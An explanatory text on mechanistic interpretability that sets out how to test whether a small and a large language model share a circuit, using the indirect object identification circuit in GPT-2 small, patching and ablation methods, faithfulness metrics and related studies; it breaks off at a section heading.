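# Showing that a small model and a large model share a mechanism

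## Circuits, features and the experiments that reveal them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Its most detailed results come from small models, because researchers can analyse a small network almost completely but cannot yet do so for a large one. When a large language model does something unexpected, researchers often find or train a small model that does it too, work out the cause in the small model, and offer that cause as the explanation for both. This assumes that the two models produce the behaviour by the same mechanism.

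Behaviour alone cannot support that assumption. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes two tiny artificial networks, one with four units that feed back into each other and one that passes signals along a chain in a single direction. At a chosen delay after the input, both respond identically to every input, so no number of trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay could tell them apart. Recordings from a single interior unit, however, distinguished them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. In a less contrived case, people and image classifiers can both recognise an elephant, but Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite evidence that classifiers rely more than people do on the texture of the hide. A small model may likewise produce the same behaviour as a large one through a different mechanism,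 and then the explanation of the small model does not carry over.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that predict the next piece of a text. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it keeps an activation vector, a list of numbers that at first encodes only the token and its position. This vector, which researchers call the residual stream, passes through a stack of layers that each read it and add something to it.

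Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes a "query" at the current position and a "key" at each position up to that point. Where the query and key match well, the head gives that position a large share of its attention and adds a transformed copy of the information there, the "value", to the current vector. Saying that a head attends to a word means only that this share is large. The MLP works on one position at a time and transforms the information already there. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and turns those into probabilities for the next token.

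A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French or containing a repeated name, that a model represents, usually as a direction in its activations. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a single neuron or attention head often responds to several unrelated features. A circuit is a set of such components and their connections that together produce a given behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the modern field to work around 2020 that treated networks as interpretable features combined by algorithms a person could follow.

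### Three interventions on one pair of sentences

The standard example of a circuit comes from the indirect object identification (IOI) task. A model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) pair a sentence like this with a corrupted version that differs in one word, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is "John".

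The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for a chosen wrong answer. Here it is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", on both sentences. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer it to probability for two reasons. First, the logit difference isolates the choice between the names, because a component that raises both scores equally leaves it unchanged. Second, components add to logits roughly linearly, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

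Suppose, with invented numbers, a model's logit difference is 3.5 on the original sentence and −3.5 on the corrupted one. Suppose also that a late head A copies a name into the output, and an earlier head B writes a signal that steers A away from the repeated name.

Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what changes. The crudest method sets head A's output to zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later layers may depend on A's typical output. Mean ablation instead replaces the output with its average over many similar sentences. This removes information that varies between the sentences, such as which name to copy, and keeps information they share, such as the fact that a name comes next. Mean ablation of A reduces the logit difference from 3.5 to 2.4.

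Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted sentence and saves head B's output, then runs the original sentence and overwrites B's output with the saved one. The logit difference falls from 3.5 to 1.3. Since the two sentences differ only in who gives the drink, the drop must come from how B handles that difference. The researcher can also insert B's output from the original sentence into the corrupted run, which raises the logit difference from −3.5 to, say, −1.4.

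Neither experiment shows which later components use B's output, because all of them receive the altered vector. Path patching tests a single connection by sending B's output from the corrupted run only to head A, while the rest of the network receives the original. If the logit difference now falls from 3.5 to 1.7, most of the effect of patching B comes through the link from B to A. This is evidence that the circuit includes that link as well as the two components it joins.

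### Necessary, sufficient, faithful

A part is necessary if removing it breaks the behaviour, and sufficient if keeping only that part preserves the behaviour. Patching from the corrupted run into the original one tests whether a part is necessary. Patching from the original run into the corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

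A component can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary if another component does the same job. For example, two heads, C and D, might each copy "Mary" strongly enough to decide the answer. Ablating both brings the logit difference from 3.5 to zero, but ablating either one alone lowers it only to 3.3, because the other still produces the answer. When two steps run in series, each is necessary but not sufficient, because the behaviour fails if either is broken, and restoring one does not help while the other is still broken.

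Sufficiency is also easy to overrate for late components. A late head's saved output already contains the results of every earlier step, so it can restore the right answer by itself even though the head performs only the last part of the computation.

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour when everything outside it is disrupted. Faithfulness is often scored as the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the evidence for a circuit as strong only when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples not used to find the circuit.

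### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, a model with about 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They started at the logits and worked backwards, using path patching to find which heads affect the output directly, then which heads affect those, and so on. They ended with 26 heads in seven roles. Together the heads carry out a simple algorithm: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

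In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero. The positions refer to the sentence about Mary and John.

| Role | Heads | Acts at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" |
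| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies: "Mary", "John" or both |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" |

Previous-token heads pass on the identity of the word before. At "went" they write that the preceding token was "John".

When "John" appears a second time, duplicate-token heads attend to its first occurrence and pass on both the fact that the name is repeated and the position where it first appeared.

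Induction heads, which attend to the token that followed the current token's last occurrence, provide much the same information in a different way. At the second "John", they attend to "went", where the previous-token heads wrote information about the first "John", and they output a pointer to that first "John".

S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the answer. Their output feeds into the queries of the name-mover heads and shifts those heads' attention away from "John". Wang and colleagues separated two signals in this output, one for the name and one for its position. They replaced the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads with outputs from sentences in which either signal was missing or reversed. The logit difference was then close to 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, where each variable is 1 for the original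 signal and −1 for the reversed one, and the name variable is 0 for an unrelated name. Reversing both signals changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Position has a larger effect than the name, so the information these heads pass on is mostly a location in the sentence.

Name-mover heads pass the answer to the output. They give the correct name 59% of their attention on average and copy whatever they attend to. Wang and colleagues tested the copying by passing a name through each head's value computation and checking whether that name was among the five highest resulting logits. It was more than 95% of the time for name-mover heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

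Backup name-mover heads contribute little until a researcher ablates the regular name-movers, and then they pass on the name instead. Ablating all three regular name-movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%. The term "backup" may be misleading, because Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that seven of the ten IOI heads their intervention could reach respond in proportion to the disturbance, through a coupling that exists before any ablation.

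Negative name-mover heads attend to names as the name-movers do but write in the opposite direction, which lowers the logit of the correct answer. Wang and colleagues guess that this hedging protects the model from very confident mistakes, but they did not test the idea.

### How much of the behaviour the circuit accounts for

Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. When every head outside the circuit was mean-ablated, the logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit's 26 heads recover 87% of it. The circuit uses 1.1% of all (head, token position) pairs. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) later replicated the result in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, measuring 3.484 for the model and 3.119 for the circuit, a ratio of 0.895.

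These figures are for attention heads, with every MLP layer still running. Most MLP layers seem dispensable individually, but when Wang and colleagues ablated all the MLP layers after the first, the logit difference dropped to −1.1. The circuit describes how information moves between words but leaves open much of what happens to it at each word.

A high score also doesn't show that the list of heads is complete. A cut-down circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, closer than the full circuit did. Wang and colleagues added a harder test, which removes the same heads from both the circuit and the model and checks whether their logit differences still match. The full circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or all the heads in one role, but the cut-down circuit failed. A search for the most damaging sets found some that left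 a gap of up to 3.09 between the full circuit and the model, almost as large as the model's original logit difference.

The 87% also depends on how it is measured. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the circuit fixed and varied the ablation. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score, to a median well above 100% in the version closest to the circuit Wang and colleagues describe. Replacing activations with those from another sentence, instead of with averages, lowered it. Under any one method, scores varied widely from sentence to sentence. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation tests both whether the mechanism produces a name at all and which name it produces, whereas mean ablation tests only the choice between names. A comparison between two models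 has to use the same method for both, because a difference in method can otherwise be mistaken for a difference in mechanism.

A circuit can also behave differently from the full model on new kinds of sentences. Nainani and colleagues repeated both names by inserting a remark such as "Mary was happy" just before John gives the drink. An algorithm that discards repeated names should then have no name left to output. The full model's logit difference fell to 2.118, but the circuit's was 2.722, so the circuit did better than the model it is supposed to explain. The test itself caused this result. Ablating everything outside the circuit also cut the path by which the second "Mary" reaches the duplicate-token heads, so the isolated circuit could no longer confuse the two repetitions as the full model does.

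Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, scored the same 26 heads at 0.956 on a normalised measure of faithfulness. The circuit agreed with GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the prompts that the model answers correctly, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. On the rest of the model's errors, the circuit gave the right name. GPT-2 small errs on fewer than 1% of IOI prompts, so this disagreement barely affects an average over all prompts.

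Zhang and colleagues then restored 63 omitted combinations of head and position. On new prompts, this raised the share of errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while random additions with the same structure reached at most 41.3%. Some of the restored heads carried information about the object in the sentence. When they replaced the original object's content with that of the word "snack", the circuit returned to the correct name on 107 of the 137 errors it had newly reproduced. The object therefore affects which name the circuit outputs, although the three-step algorithm doesn't include it.

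These IOI results all come from GPT-2 small. For other tasks, Zhang and colleagues found similar gaps between correct and wrong answers in models up to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, though several shrank once they matched prompts by the model's uncertainty. If a researcher finds the 26-head pattern in a larger model, they have matched the part of GPT-2 small that produces the correct name, but the two models could still make errors for different reasons.

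## Stating what is supposed to be the same

The claim that a larger model has "the same circuit" as GPT-2 small could mean that both models answer "Mary", that both have name-mover heads, or that both find the answer by discarding the repeated name. Each reading needs its own evidence, since one can be true while another is false. The table gives five versions of the claim for the IOI task, roughly from weakest to strongest, each precise enough for an experiment to refute. The thresholds are only examples.

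| What is the same | Claim about the larger model | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | It prefers the correct name on at least 95% of new IOI sentences, as GPT-2 small does | Accuracy below 95% |
| Roles | Some heads attend mainly to the correct name at the final "to" and copy whatever name they attend to; ablating them does more damage than ablating equally many random heads in the same layers | No set of heads meets all these conditions |
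| Connections | Most of the S-inhibition heads' effect passes through the queries of the name-mover heads | Patching that link alone gives less than half the effect |
| Algorithm | Inserting the "repeated name" signal from another sentence changes the answer as the rule "discard the repeated name" predicts, in at least 90% of sentence pairs | The answer stays the same or changes in some other way in more than 10% of pairs |
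| Coding | A linear map fitted on half of the names translates this signal from GPT-2 small's activations into the larger model's | The translated signal fails on the other half of the names |

Even the behavioural claim depends on which sentences it covers. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on different variants of one task can share few connections, and that a circuit found on one variant may reproduce the model's behaviour poorly on another. A larger model might therefore share GPT-2 small's mechanism on one sentence template but not another.

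A claim about roles should not specify the number of heads. *Same behavior, different mechanism* measures the smallest set of heads that carries the IOI answer, meaning that patching those heads from a second sentence switches the model to that sentence's answer more than 90% of the time. GPT-2 small needs three heads. Five models with the same architecture, differing from each other only in their random starting weights, need two each. All six models are at least 98.9% accurate. For recalling a country's capital, a 1.5-billion-parameter model needs two heads, while the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models in the same family need three, so the number doesn't rise steadily with size.

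Matches between whole components can also be too easy to find. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which covers models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, finds that circuits for different tasks consist largely of the same MLP layers. Finding those layers in two models' circuits is therefore weak evidence that the models share a mechanism for any particular task. Individual neurons are more specific to a task, but the important ones change from one example to the next.

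A claim about connections has to be tested by cutting connections. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, which are open language models of different sizes trained on the same data, here with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits were for a copying task in which the model should produce "D" after "A B C D … A B C". Circuits scored up to 85 percentage points higher when the researchers kept every outgoing connection of the selected components than when they kept only the selected connections, so the more lenient test can't confirm a claim about connections.

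The same experiment also shows that different connections don't necessarily mean a different mechanism. Makou and colleagues varied only how common the copied tokens were in the training data, and found different connections for rare and common tokens. Yet the connections specific to one frequency band also helped on the others, and a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The tests could detect real differences, since they distinguished two rules in small transformers that used separate components for each. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that circuits obtained under different but defensible analysis choices were not functionally interchangeable, so a researcher has to test interchangeability rather than assume it.

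Two models can have components with the same roles and connections but pass different information between them. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small mostly pass on a position, but a larger model could have the same heads with the same links and mostly pass on the name. Both models would still discard the repeated name, so whether they share an algorithm depends on how finely the researcher describes it. Algorithms can also differ when described at the same level of detail, as with the two that small networks can learn for modular addition. The order of the table is only rough here, because two networks can follow the same algorithm but divide its steps among their components differently. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) avoids matching parts by defining two interpretations as equivalent if all their possible implementations are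 equivalent.

The claim about coding matters when someone wants to reuse a tool, such as a direction that steers the small model. Two models might compute the same intermediate value but store it differently. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, whose "onion" representations are clearly non-linear. A model that stored the same values linearly could use the same algorithm as these networks, but no linear map would translate between their representations.

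### Trott's five axes

Neuroscientists face a similar problem, because no two brains have the same cells in the same places. They match cells by criteria such as gene expression, connectivity and function. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five comparable axes for language models:

- **Functional:** components in both models meet the same functional definition, wherever they are.
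- **Developmental:** they emerge at a similar point in training, for instance after 2 billion tokens.
- **Positional:** they occupy the same layer, or the same relative depth.
- **Relational:** they interact with other components in the same way, for instance by sitting in the layer just after heads with some other function.
- **Configurational:** they correspond to the same region or geometric arrangement in the space of weights or activations.

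A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so it is not on the list. If the same model were retrained from new random weights, there would be no reason to expect head 3 to do the same job.

The functional and relational axes correspond closely to the table's claims about roles and connections, and the configurational axis is closest to coding. Timing and position, by contrast, don't describe a computation, so they can only be indirect evidence that two computations match.

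Trott tested these two axes on heads that attend to the previous token. He used nine training runs, or seeds, for each of four Pythia sizes: 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. At 16 checkpoints during training, he gave each model sentences from ten English stories and measured what share of each head's attention went from a token to the one just before it. He then tracked the highest-scoring head in each model.

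The timing of previous-token attention was very regular. It tended to emerge near training step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Its trajectories had an average correlation of 0.99 between two seeds of the same model size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. The remaining differences were systematic. In larger models, this attention appeared slightly earlier, rose faster and peaked higher. Its position was much less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 or layer 4 depending on the seed, and across sizes they tended only weakly towards the middle layers.

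The high correlations are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than they look. Any two curves that start low, rise near step 1,000 and then level off will correlate strongly, whatever the heads do. Trott notes that several other specialised circuits also begin to form between about 2 and 10 billion tokens, so a head could match in timing but belong to a different circuit. The study also measured only where heads attend. Trott acknowledges in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that establishing what the heads contribute to the model's predictions would take a causal intervention.

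### Is function the only requirement?

Trott regards function as "probably the only strictly necessary axis" and the others as adding confidence. The copying experiment supports his claim about necessity, since circuits with different connections turned out to be interchangeable. Function also seems necessary because nobody would call a head in the larger model a name-mover if it formed at the right time and depth but copied nothing.

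Whether function is also enough depends on how one defines it. Trott's informal criterion is that knocking out each circuit changes behaviour in similar ways. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows that such a test can establish little. Yavuz selected 12 neurons that mattered for multiple-choice questions about capital cities in Qwen3-0.6B, a 600-million-parameter model. Setting them to zero reduced the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The neurons' effects were almost perfectly additive, and zeroing the same group lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, the answers barely changed. The activations were nearly constant across questions, and he found no evidence that they carried information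 about the particular question.

Two models could each contain such a group and pass the knock-out criterion without sharing any step that picks out the right city. A functional claim should therefore specify what information a component passes on, and the test should replace only that information, as patching between matched sentences does.

Matching function may be enough to say that two heads do the same job, but an explanation with several steps carries over to another model only if the relations between components match too. The explanation of IOI in GPT-2 small predicts that disturbing the S-inhibition heads will redirect the name-movers. That prediction would fail in a larger model that has name-movers but steers them differently.

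### Many explanations can fit the same network

If a strict enough test left only one explanation for each network, comparing two networks would just mean comparing their explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet et al., 2025) checks whether this happens in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR has many equivalent formulas. For instance, "one or the other, but not both" gives the same outputs as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", but computes different intermediate values.

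Starting from circuits, they ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Each could be read as a system of logic gates in 536 ways on average, all consistent with the neurons' activations. Starting from algorithms, they took two candidate formulas and searched for groups of neurons that behaved like the formulas' intermediate values under intervention. They found 159 ways to match these values to neurons perfectly, with at least one for each formula.

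These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they put the same algorithm in different neurons, which could reflect redundancy. Also, running a sub-network alone tests only whether it is sufficient. But the two formulas are different algorithms, and both passed the intervention test perfectly.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem, because several can be equally small, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a different explanation. Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic option of accepting any explanation that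 lets us predict and control the network well enough. That may be enough for a single model, but it is riskier when the explanation must also apply to a larger one, because two explanations that agree on the small model can lead to different predictions about the large one.

These were toy networks, but part of the problem also appears in language models. Yavuz asked models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters questions such as who the villain is in the story of the main character of *The Lion King*. Patching 12 neurons with their activations from a question about the main character changed the preferred answer from "Scar" to "Simba". He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Among the questions where patching all 12 changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone in 3 of 10 for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. A researcher who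 found one subset in one model and the other subset in a second model might wrongly conclude that the mechanisms differ.

Biologists use the term degeneracy when different structures produce the same output. Prinz and colleagues gave the classic example in 2004 with the pyloric network, a small circuit that produces a regular rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. As *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* recounts, similar activity can arise from vastly different strengths of ion channels and synapses. Stress can reveal these differences. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* reports that extreme temperatures make the rhythm break down differently in different animals. Similarly, two language models that agree on ordinary sentences may behave differently under ablation or on unusual input, so those are the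 conditions for comparing them.

### If any mapping is allowed, any algorithm fits

Causal abstraction is the most formal way to test whether a network implements an algorithm. The researcher takes two inputs, runs the algorithm on the first, and replaces one intermediate value with the value it takes on the second. The researcher then makes the corresponding replacement inside the network and checks whether the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the two answers agree.

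A network may spread the value over many neurons. A researcher can find it by training an alignment map, an invertible function that rearranges a layer's activations so that the value sits in a few coordinates. The researcher then swaps those coordinates with the ones from another input and reverses the map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task can be aligned with any network that solves the task.

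The proof rests on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
2. Each layer gives every input a different activation, so no information about the input is lost.
3. In each layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to house the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

Because the activation identifies the input exactly, an unrestricted map can recover the input, compute the algorithm's intermediate value, and convert the result into an activation that produces the required answer. The map then does the computation, and the network provides little more than a record of the input.

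Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They tested a simple IOI algorithm whose only intermediate value is whether the names follow the order "A and B … A gave to B" or "A and B … B gave to A". With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm perfectly fitted Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters even before training, when their weights were random. Finding that a small and a large model both "implement" an algorithm in this unrestricted sense is therefore no evidence that they share a mechanism.

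Restricting the map, usually to linear maps, makes the test informative again. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to a perfect fit only at the end of training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's skill at the task. But a linear map can miss a value that the network stores non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported no known case of this in a pretrained language model in 2025, though Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence for non-linear codings. The choice of map therefore remains an assumption about how models store information.

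Another restriction is to fit the map on some inputs and test it on others. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, the non-linear map failed. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network is also a useful control, because a good fit there must come from the map.

Requiring the map to be linear does not guarantee that the model uses the feature it finds. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) invented a rule that English doesn't have: masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman next to the counter are". A linear map still found a feature in Pythia-1B that seemed to control the verb according to this rule. The model has one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that favours plural verbs. The map found an axis that combined the two, so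 swapping a value along it moved the activation along both directions at once, although the model doesn't normally connect them.

The same thing can happen with a plausible hypothesis. In Llama-3.1-8B, Sutter and colleagues found a two-dimensional subspace that appeared to hold the carried 1 in two-digit addition, since intervening on it changed the tens digit as predicted. But when they removed the entire subspace, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't use the subspace, but it isn't conclusive, because other components could have compensated for the loss.

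They also propose checking where unaltered inputs lie in activation space. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences lie in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the false features, both groups lay in a region where interventions didn't change the answer, and the direction that separated them was perpendicular to the one that controlled the output. A convincing match should therefore use a restricted map that works on new inputs, fails on an untrained network and finds a part that the model needs.

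### How much a match should count

Some matches would be likely even if two models worked differently. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds after the match = odds before × P(match if the mechanism is shared) ÷ P(match if it is not)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a finding if the two models share a mechanism, divided by its probability if they don't. Suppose a researcher starts at even odds that GPT-2 small and a larger model share a mechanism, then finds that both have previous-token heads that formed near training step 1,000. If such a match would occur in 90% of cases with a shared mechanism and 60% of cases without one, the ratio is 1.5, and the probability of a shared mechanism rises only from 0.50 to 0.60.

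A more distinctive match might be that reversing the position signal in the S-inhibition heads changes the logit difference at least twice as much as reversing the name signal, as it does in GPT-2 small. If this would occur in 80% of cases with a shared mechanism and 5% of cases without one, the likelihood ratio is 16, and the probability of a shared mechanism rises to 0.94 if the match appears and falls to 0.17 if it doesn't. It would take seven independent matches of the weaker kind to raise the probability as much, and real matches are rarely independent, because models trained on similar text tend to develop many of the same parts.

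These percentages are invented, and the one for unshared mechanisms is the hardest to estimate. Controls can help: a researcher can run the same test on other tasks, on random components and on models known to solve the task differently, and count how often the test gives a match.

The calculation also assumes that the researcher chose which match to look for before examining the large model. Suppose they instead search for any of 20 distinctive resemblances, each with a 5% chance of appearing without a shared mechanism. If the 20 are independent, at least one will appear 64% of the time without a shared mechanism. Even if a shared mechanism guaranteed at least one, finding one would raise the probability of a shared mechanism only to 0.61, about as much as the match in timing did.

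A similar error can arise within a single model. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues) scored many candidate sets of heads on the same 100 prompts and accepted a claim about circuit size if any of them passed the threshold. This procedure accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time, and 16% of the time with 2,000 prompts. In a separate experiment on seven models of 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, the paper registered each claim, its candidate heads and the expected number of interventions before testing on new prompts. Of 223 claims, 220 held up, and the number of interventions fell within the predicted range in 89% of the tests. These claims were about how many heads suffice in one model, not whether two models match, but the experiment shows that registering such claims in advance is practical for models of this size.

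A researcher comparing a small model with a large one should write down the predicted match before examining the large one, including the prompts, the ablation method, the controls and the score that would count as failure. Otherwise, a researcher who finds no name-mover in the large model can say afterwards that it is "distributed", and no result could refute the claim that the models share a mechanism.

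## Looking for a small model's circuit in larger models

After writing down the match they expect, researchers still have to find the heads. They can't rely on the head numbers from GPT-2 small, because even retraining the same network can put the same function in different heads. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained an eight-layer, 51-million-parameter model six times, from different random weights, on stories that included a code word to recall later. All six models learned to recall it. The search for the responsible heads pointed to four heads in the first layer of one model, and to heads in the last three layers of the other five. Researchers therefore have to search for heads by what they do, and test the candidates again in every new model.

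### Confirming the behaviour

The first step is to check that each model can do the task, because a model that can't has no circuit for it. Tigges and colleagues left the 70-million-parameter Pythia model out of their IOI analysis for this reason. One useful measure is top-1 accuracy, which is how often the correct name is the model's most likely next token. Another is how often the correct name scores higher than the wrong one, even if another token scores higher than both.

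*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) reports both measures on 500 IOI prompts in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only 8 of 64 parallel sub-networks, so it uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Every word in the prompts was a single token in all three vocabularies, so a difference in how the models split words could not be mistaken for a difference in mechanism.

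All three models ranked the correct name above the other name on at least 99.6% of prompts. Top-1 accuracy was 90.4% for Pythia and 87.8% for OLMo, but only 58.6% for OLMoE, because OLMoE ranked a function word or a punctuation mark above both names on about 41% of prompts.

Xu's results also include a model called "GPT-2 124M", which had a top-1 accuracy of 13% and preferred the correct name on 57% of prompts, little better than guessing. Xu concludes that GPT-2 small does not solve IOI. However, this is almost certainly not the GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues studied, which has the same size and architecture but nearly always preferred the correct name. The paper doesn't identify the checkpoint, but Xu's companion paper lists "GPT-2 124M" as a copy trained with the nanoGPT code on a web corpus called FineWeb. The result therefore isn't evidence against the circuit in OpenAI's original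 model. It shows that two models of the same size and design can differ in whether they do the task.

### Turning roles into tests

Researchers then need a test for each role that they can apply to any head in any model. The table compares two sets of tests, again using the sentence about Mary and John. It includes copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a word the model is about to predict if that word has already appeared. The negative name-movers in GPT-2 small do this.

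| Role | Tigges and colleagues | Xu |
|---|---|---|
| Name-mover | Copies the name it attends to into the five highest logits in over 10% of cases | At the final "to", has one of the five highest ratios of attention to "Mary" over attention to "John" |
| Copy-suppression | Keeps over 10% of its effect when only its suppression of repeated words remains | No test |
| S-inhibition | Ablating its position signal lowers the logit difference and shifts the name-movers' attention from "Mary" to "John" | At the final "to", attends to "John" at least twice as much as to "Mary"; five strongest heads |
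| Induction | Above-average attention to the token after an earlier occurrence | Attention there at least 50 times that to other positions |
| Duplicate-token | Above-average attention to the earlier occurrence | No test on IOI |
| Previous-token | Average attention to the preceding token, with no cut-off | Attention there at least 100 times that to other positions |

For the later steps of the circuit, Tigges and colleagues test what a head writes or what happens without it. Xu's tests measure only where a head attends, and two heads can attend to the same word with different effects. An S-inhibition head attends to "John" and sends information to later heads. A copy-suppression head that attends to "John" lowers that name's score directly, but it would also pass Xu's S-inhibition test.

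Successor heads turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "3" into "4". *Successor Heads* (2023) defines them by this operation and reports them in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 models. Xu instead searched for them by their attention to the current token. In Pythia 1B, the highest-ranked candidate gave 91% of its attention to the previous token and only 7% to the current one. The search had found a head with a different attention pattern, so it provides little evidence about whether Pythia 1B has a head that performs the operation.

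Cut-offs need to be checked just as carefully. Name-movers in GPT-2 small pass the copying test for nearly every name, so a cut-off of 10% is very lenient by itself. Tigges and colleagues rely on a second condition, that the head affects the answer. Cut-offs also change how large a circuit appears. Xu used Pythia 410M to choose the 50-fold cut-off for induction heads. Lowering it to 30-fold in Pythia 1B raises the number of heads from three to six, although the original three already account for 94% of the effect.

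### Screening heads and intervening on them

Once the tests are ready, the researcher can screen the whole model, as Xu did by scoring every head for every role. Many heads attend mainly to the first token of the text, whatever it is. They make up 54% of heads in Pythia 1B, 68% in OLMoE and 78% in OLMo. A head that does this could also move names, so labeling each head only by its strongest attention pattern would be simpler but would miss many candidates.

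Tigges and colleagues first narrowed the search with an automatic method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if each connection carried its signal from the corrupted sentence. It needs no more passes through a large model than through a small one, whereas patching each connection in turn quickly becomes too slow as models grow. They then looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance, capped at 5% of all connections, and scored the heads in that set. Because gradients only approximate the effect of patching, they followed up with path patching.

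The next step is to intervene on the candidates both one at a time and together, because ablating single heads can miss a redundant circuit. In one of Xu's 51-million-parameter models, removing the most important head lowered accuracy at recalling the code word from 84% to 60%, but removing all four candidates lowered it to 15%.

Ablating heads only as a group can hide the ones that work against the task. On a task about which person lives in which city, Xu selected five heads in OLMo by their attention to the right city. Three helped the model, one hindered it and one made no difference. In Pythia 1B, all five heads selected the same way hindered the model, and removing them raised accuracy from 49% to 86.4%. Four of these attended mainly to the first token, so their attention to the city was probably incidental.

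### Comparing candidates with random heads

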